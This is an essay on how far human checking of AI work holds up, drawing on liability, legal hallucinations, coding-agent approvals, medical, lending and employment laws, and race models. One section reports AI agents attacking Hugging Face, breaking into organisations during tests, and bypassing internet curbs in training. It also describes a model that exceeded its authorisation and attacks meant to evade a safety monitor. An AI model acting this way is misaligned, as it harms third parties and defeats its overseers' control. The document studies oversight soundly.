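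In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini recommends liability rules that make firms bear these costs. But a firm pays only if the buyer notices the damage, traces it to the survey and makes a claim. If only one buyer in ten does so, a firm that is liable for the full £5,000 still pays only £500 per fault on average, and skips the check as before. A firm also cannot pay out more than it has, so one worth £500 million that does £5 billion of damage bears at most a tenth of it. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that the verification proposal is mainly meant to prevent.

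Courts have held companies liable for an AI's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars, which would fund little human checking of a chatbot's replies.

An insurer could require firms to check AI outputs as a condition of cover, or charge less to firms that do. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. A firm without cover has more reason to check, since it pays for its own mistakes, but it also loses an outside party that might have insisted on seeing the checks.

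### Lawyers who didn't look up their cases

Court filings are a good test of whether people check AI's work when checking is easy. Lawyers cite earlier cases to support their arguments, and AI sometimes invents cases. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two, and a lawyer who files a false one risks a fine or worse.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. The lawyer had used AI to review the brief three times but had never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he proposed to file. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who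 had reported him.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), 2,334 by late November. The list can't show how often lawyers fail to check, because it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and no one knows how many filings written with AI were sound. Charlotin doesn't think the number is large, all things considered.

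Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases on the list in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885, and many of them probably didn't know that AI invents cases, or how to look one up. But 587 involved lawyers, who have far less excuse. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. The rise came well after *Mata v. Avianca*, a widely reported 2023 case in which a judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

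The cost of checking citations, compared with the typical penalty, helps explain why some lawyers don't check them. Where a court ordered an American lawyer to pay, the median amount was $3,000, by Vaquill's count. Suppose a brief has 60 citations, each takes two minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking them all costs $600, so a lawyer who considered only the typical penalty would skip the check if he thought he had less than a one-in-five chance of having to pay. He would be ignoring the risk to his reputation and licence, and the risk that his client would lose the case because of him.

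Many lawyers probably never make this calculation and simply trust the software. Higher fines do little to change the behaviour of people who don't know they are taking a risk. Some lawyers may see no need to check because they use specialised research tools that search real cases before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools still hallucinate 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

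Robert reports that cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, so the fall is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, that found the newest models almost never cite nonexistent academic sources.

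Better models also change what users need to check. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a warning that the risks of using AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material. For instance, an AI may cite a real case that doesn't support the argument. Someone has to read the case to find that out, which takes much longer than confirming that it exists. As mistakes become rarer and harder to find, each check takes more work and catches fewer of them, so people have less reason to check.

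Scientists don't reliably check their references either, even though a quick search is usually enough and their own names are on the papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

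### People who approve almost everything

AI coding agents give people many more chances to check, but most people rarely take them. Claude Code, for example, can ask permission before running a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people aren't reading the requests.

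Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the surveyor in the earlier example caught only 13.6 per cent of faults, his £20 check would prevent £6.80 of harm, and a firm with full liability would still have no financial reason to pay for it.

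The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users also arrange to see fewer requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. About half of command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

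People seem to hand over more control as they gain experience. According to the technology site The Decoder, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic thinks they stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is reasonable for code written on a spare copy of a project, but it doesn't meet the limit's requirement that people check before harm is done, because an agent could delete customer records before anyone interrupts it.

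Anthropic responded by replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. In "auto mode", a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach beyond the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced it would extend the mode to most Claude apps.

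In the experiment with the testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Using both auto mode and human approval would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results and collected most of the data. An outside firm, Apollo Research, also tested auto mode's check against attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

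On these figures, auto mode is safer than asking a bored person to approve every command, but that doesn't mean it keeps to the limit. The limit lets people use trusted tools to check an AI's work, but auto mode looks for dangerous actions, so someone still has to check that the finished code is correct. Anthropic says engineers at Adobe and at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, let agents work in auto mode and then review the finished changes.

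Users are more careful with bigger decisions. When Claude presents a plan for approval before starting work, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of these rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, but people are clearly reading the plans. A company that wants its staff to keep to the limit should probably ask them to approve a few important decisions rather than hundreds of small ones.

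### Do tools lose to agents?

Competition may also push companies past the limit. The best-known argument for this is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information, and people decide what to do with it, while an agent AI acts on its own. Gwern argues that agents will be worth more, partly because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each action. For example, a trading program that must ask before every purchase will lose to one that buys at once.

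He also thinks that agents will be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem, and it can learn from the results. An AI built only to answer medical questions would give better answers if it could decide which tests to order. On this view, even a company that only wants good advice has a reason to build an agent.

Companies have largely done as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although keener or more skilled programmers may also be more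 likely to turn it on.

One objection is that most of an AI's ability comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed body of text, so a tool could be nearly as clever as an agent. This was more convincing in the early days of ChatGPT, before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts. Even so, the way a model is trained doesn't determine how much freedom its users must give it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. It attributes the trend toward more autonomy partly to the usual benchmarks, which score agents only on how well they finish tasks alone.

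Gwern's argument is a serious problem for the version of the verification limit in which people must approve each action in advance, because he expects competition to eliminate that waiting. It matters much less if people check only the finished product. The agents that translated Bun, for example, worked with great freedom because tests could check the result. A company can use agents and stay within the limit, so long as it can check the finished work and the agents can't do serious harm along the way.

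Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that competition favours weak control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, so companies have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Self-driving cars are a good example. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a street. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the following year, while Waymo, a rival with a better safety record, kept expanding.

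Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition has often made industries less safe, citing American meatpacking and nineteenth-century steamboats. They say this happened because companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents, and ended when regulation made the companies bear it themselves. Catalini, Hui and Wu would agree with most of that. The two groups disagree mainly about how often an AI's failures will resemble a robotaxi accident, which people hear about the next day and can trace to one company. An AI tutor that leaves pupils a little more ignorant each year could stay profitable for a long time because the harm is harder to notice and trace.

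### What the AI companies did in 2026

AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to train or release a model they can't fully control. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Even a company that many people consider unusually cautious was unwilling to stop while its rivals continued, which is what Gwern's argument would lead us to expect.

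Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work later that year. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and announced at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

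In September OpenAI went further. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

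These decisions must have been expensive, and they count against the view that companies always give in to competition. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite GPT-6.1 Astra as a product too poorly controlled to sell. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, often in public. OpenAI also went ahead with GPT-6 Astra despite finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because the company found the problem before customers had the model. It could do so because tests can detect when a model oversteps its permissions. None of these decisions restricted AI to work that people can check, and a model that behaved well in every test could still be sold to write legal advice or business plans whose faults nobody would notice for years.

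## Have laws that require human-checkable decisions held?

A law can make a company check an AI's work even when skipping the check would be cheaper. Several laws already require that humans be able to check decisions in medicine, lending and employment, and their record gives some idea of how well a broader limit on AI would work.

### Advice a doctor can check for herself

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and software can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises doctors, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

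1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

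The fourth condition closely resembles the version of the verification limit that requires a checkable justification. But the law doesn't ban software that fails it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that such software remains a device under FDA regulation, so its maker may have to satisfy the regulator instead. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to make their software's advice checkable.

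According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers state which patients the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor could use this to notice that a tool developed for adults is being used for a child. These disclosures help less with checking a single recommendation, since she can know how developers validated a model without knowing why it recommended this drug for this patient.

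The condition also concerns what the software is *intended* to do. The wording that the FDA quotes doesn't require a maker to show how many bad recommendations doctors catch. A tool that listed its sources beside every answer could qualify even if most doctors never opened them.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its reading of the exemption. It had expected exempt software to offer doctors more than one option. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will no longer enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without review, while Cooley calls the changes incremental.

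The fourth condition remains because only Congress can remove it, and the FDA made it stricter in one respect. National Law Review reports that when the agency judges whether a doctor can review the software's advice, it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. Urgency matters because a doctor whose patient is in cardiac arrest has no time to read the sources.

### Utah removes the doctor in stages

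Utah is testing AI prescription renewals without a doctor's check. In January 2026, the state announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, the startup that runs the AI. A 2024 law lets Utah temporarily waive rules for such trials (HLTH, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the AI to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed.

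The trial has three phases. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can prescribe alone, and reviewers then sample about 10 per cent. HLTH adds that random audits follow as the AI gains autonomy. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99 per cent of the time.

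The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state hadn't consulted it. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or drug interactions may have appeared. Patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

The Utah Department of Commerce replied in April, in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), that the trial was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Doctronic would have to show that it was consistently safe before moving to the second phase, in which a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the AI issues them. A later check can still prevent harm, since a patient will probably be fine if a doctor cancels a mistaken 90-day renewal of a blood pressure drug the next morning. But reviewing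 only a 10 per cent sample leaves the other 90 per cent of renewals unchecked.

The Utah Department of Commerce has set numerical targets for a second trial, with a company called Legion. Doctors must review the first 250 requests in advance, and their rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99 per cent. The AI can't start new drugs or change doses, and it must pass the patient to a person if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or severe side effects.

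These targets measure how often doctors agree with the AI, which is high when the AI is right but also when doctors miss its mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 10 of the first 250 requests wrong, and the doctors catch four of those mistakes and reject no correct decisions. They would agree with the AI 98.4 per cent of the time, so it would pass, although six patients would have received a bad renewal. At the same error rate, the AI would make 40 mistakes in the next 1,000 requests. If the doctors still caught 40 per cent of them, they would disagree 16 times and the AI would fail. But if hundreds of good renewals had made the doctors less watchful and they caught only nine, the AI would pass.

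Utah is still loosening the limit more carefully than most companies do, since it set the stages in advance and requires evidence at each one. California has instead added a restriction. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

### Why the bank said no

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give the specific, principal reasons when they turn someone down. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, applied this duty to complex algorithms, so a lender that can't tell why its model refused someone can't lawfully use the model for that decision.

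Some lenders use a second method to estimate which factors influenced a model's decision. The CFPB allowed this only if lenders could validate the estimates, and warned that validation might be impossible for some models. An easier way around the rule was to tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said lenders couldn't do this if that reason wasn't the real one.

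A true reason lets an applicant catch some mistakes. If the bank says she hasn't been in her job long enough, she can check whether it has the right starting date. But the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example of an acceptable reason, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. She has no way to tell whether the bank's model predicts well.

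The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. According to NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB didn't question their content or conclusions in the notice. The withdrawal wasn't necessarily final, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) describes a May 2026 circular with much the same message, but the description matches the 2022 circular so closely that Liput may have confused the two.

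The duty comes from the Act and its main regulation, so it still applies without the guidance. However, the bureau has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Applicants can still sue, but those given a false reason may never learn that it is false.

In April 2026 the CFPB also removed a different kind of check. Its regulation had recognised that a lender could break the law if its methods put a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* reports that the new rule ends this recognition. Explanations can't easily replace the check, because a pattern that is obvious across 10,000 refusals may be invisible to any one of the people refused.

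From January 2027, Colorado will add to the duty to explain by requiring banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. Banks will also have to show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

### Two rulings from the EU's highest court

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but even then they can usually ask for a human to step in. Because the right only covers decisions that are solely automated, companies can avoid it by putting a person at the end of the process.

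A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which wouldn't reveal how it weighed the applicant's data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the bank would have made a decision it couldn't explain, and SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have had no duty to do so.

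The ruling stops companies from avoiding the law merely by splitting scoring and lending decisions between them. They can still argue about how strongly a lender relied on the score. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, based on 12 criteria, that consumers can calculate themselves. If other firms do the same, the law will have changed scoring models as well as compliance documents.

In February 2025 the court decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome,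 for example that she would have passed with €200 more income a month (an invented figure).

The court also limited firms' use of trade secrets to justify withholding information. A firm that wants to keep something confidential must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's. Someone with the expertise to test an explanation may therefore see the information it is based on. These rulings have strengthened the European rule. The American rule has kept its wording but lost much of its federal enforcement.

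### Broader rules in Europe and California

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to every use the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices. Developers must design systems for these uses so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

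The article also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since faulty advice misled many of the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

Nobody knows yet how well Article 14 works, because the EU has postponed it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

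California's rule on dismissals became narrower before it became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill in October 2025, partly because it imposed duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports. An April 2026 analysis for the California Legislature shows that its successor, SB 947, required a human investigation whenever software *helped* an employer decide to discipline or dismiss someone. A second legislative analysis shows that by June the duty applied only if the employer *primarily relied* on the software. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that lawmakers also dropped protections for gig workers and a duty to give advance notice.

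California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that a manager can't just approve the system's decision and must support it with evidence, such as performance reviews.

Suppose a warehouse's software flags its slowest packer for dismissal. A manager who talks to the packer's supervisor might learn that the packer's scanner was broken all month. But CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) interprets the law as also letting the reviewer use the system's own data as support. If the manager checks only the scanner log, she will confirm that the software read it correctly but won't learn that the scanner was broken. An employer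 could also avoid the duty to investigate by claiming that the software was one factor among several.

### Can people do what these laws require?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many such rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

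Green's larger worry is that the rules then legitimise flawed systems. Suppose a benefits office buys fraud-detection software, and a fifth of the people it flags are innocent. When critics object, the office answers that a caseworker reviews every case, but she has four minutes for each and approves nearly every fraud flag. The rule lets the office keep software it might otherwise have had to defend as accurate or give up, and the caseworker takes the blame when an innocent family loses its income.

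Evidence since 2022, such as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, mostly supports Green's view of what people can do. His argument applies most directly to rules that require only that a person be involved. Article 14 could become such a rule if regulators decide that a trained employee with a stop button is enough.

It applies less well to the duty to give reasons. A refused applicant, unlike a caseworker on her fiftieth file of the day, knows facts such as when she started her job and has a strong motive to look for mistakes. But applicants will only catch mistakes that hurt them, so loans approved by mistake go unchallenged.

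The best reply to Green is to keep the human check but require evidence that it works, which is close to his own recommendation. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to show that using one is appropriate and that research supports the planned oversight. The public could then review the agency's case and could reject it.

Planting known mistakes is one way to get this evidence. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage to see whether staff notice. Utah could add faulty renewals to the queue and withdraw them before they reached a pharmacy. If it planted 100, the doctors would have to catch at least 96 for the state to be 95 per cent confident that they catch more than 90 per cent of mistakes like these. The state would also have to count the good renewals they rejected.

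Such a test measures only how well people catch planted mistakes. The AI's real mistakes may be more convincing, as they were after the training that Wen and colleagues studied. The state would also have to repeat the test whenever Doctronic changed its model. Planting mistakes requires someone who knows the right answer, so the method works much better for prescriptions and citations than for a pension plan.

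None of the laws described here sets a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. If one did, some human checks would fail to meet it. Regulators could then give reviewers more time or better evidence, or let a tested program do the checking, as Anthropic did with auto mode. Where neither people nor programs could meet the minimum, regulators would have to keep AI out of the decision or openly accept that nobody can check it.

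## Would rival states keep to the limit?

A law against using AI advice that nobody can check doesn't bind foreign governments. It may not bind a country's own armed forces either. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes military systems. A government might therefore support the limit in principle but still abandon it because it expects a rival to abandon it.

### Why rivals cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

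score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the AI works safely, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

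The teams' skill is spread evenly between 0 and µ. The smaller µ is, the less skill matters and the more easily a weak team can win by cutting corners.

Suppose first that the teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. All n of them use safety level s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. This would raise its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins would now carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

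s = µ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. At this level, no team benefits from changing its own safety while the others keep theirs. If µ and e are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams settle at 0.2 and cause one 80 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity would make the race between two teams completely safe.

If all the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but its caution depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking would be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking if s is more than Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety level at Δ/e and takes hardly any precautions when it is only just ahead.

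With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the race. Knowing everyone's can be safer if enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot. Extra teams usually add to the danger, as they do in this example, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

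These results depend on strong assumptions: the first team to finish wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, and they can't make binding agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape the race by building trust, merging or agreeing to take more care than they would choose alone.

### From building AI to taking its advice

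If two rival governments have AI systems that recommend military plans, and each plan takes experts weeks to check, the safety level s can stand for the share of plans a government checks before acting. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI, or "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. A leader who believes this accepts the model's assumption that the winner takes everything, and will find it hard to justify waiting weeks for a check.

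Faster checks would reduce the temptation to skip them. Suppose full caution slowed a team only half as much, so that its score was c − s/2. By the earlier reasoning, teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, would double their level of safety, up to the maximum of 1. Two bitter rivals with µ = 1 would raise theirs from 0.5 to 1. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs could help states keep to the limit as well as making it cheaper for companies. They would help much less with advice that can be tested only by waiting, such as how an enemy will react to a blockade.

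The model fits a race to build a decisive weapon, in which a government may believe that coming second means defeat. It fits most other government decisions less well, because they have no point at which one country wins. If one country uses unchecked AI advice to redesign its school curriculum, its neighbour can wait a few years to see how well the children learn.

In 2024, ARIA, the British research agency, set out to build an international consensus on a strict version of the limit. Its Safeguarded AI programme argued that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, which block any output that lacks a proof of safety. But in May 2026, Ammann wrote that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". ARIA now concentrates on making society more resilient, for example with software that is much harder to attack.

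That is one funding agency's judgement of an especially demanding form of the limit. But ARIA had a strong reason to be hopeful, since it had built its programme around the idea. Its new plan needs much less cooperation, because a country with a formally verified firewall is better protected whether or not its rivals have one.

### Human control of weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree that people should control the most dangerous weapons. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want a machine to launch missiles on its own. Their agreement also still allows leaders to act on AI advice that nobody can check. If an AI warning system reported incoming missiles, a president would still decide how to respond, but he might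 have only minutes, which is too little time to find out whether the report was true.

Trump and Xi appear to have reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

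The understanding is broader than the nuclear statement, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a phrase that could mean many things. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

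Bessent's wording is also unclear. He first mentioned *any* military decision and then only *major* actions, and nobody has said publicly what counts as a major action. Being involved in a decision is much less than being able to check it. An officer who approves a new target every ten seconds is involved, but he has no time to notice that one is a school bus.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions people must make, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. The United States is also expanding its use of military AI. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up the country's AI and drone forces. Frudd reports that two Senate bills introduced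 in June to protect human judgement in the armed forces have not passed.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government may react when a supplier tries to set the limit. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The first prohibition resembles the version of the verification limit that requires a person to approve each action in advance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree and that the company refused on 26 February.

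In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August, a federal judge in California struck one down, ruling that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

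The appeals court's reasons matter for any safety limit built into a military product. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, even though Anthropic meant no harm.

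Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

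The Pentagon didn't find it easy to stop using Claude. It used the model to support operations in the war with Iran even after talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's estimate that its exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, so refusing its own government's terms was expensive but not ruinous.

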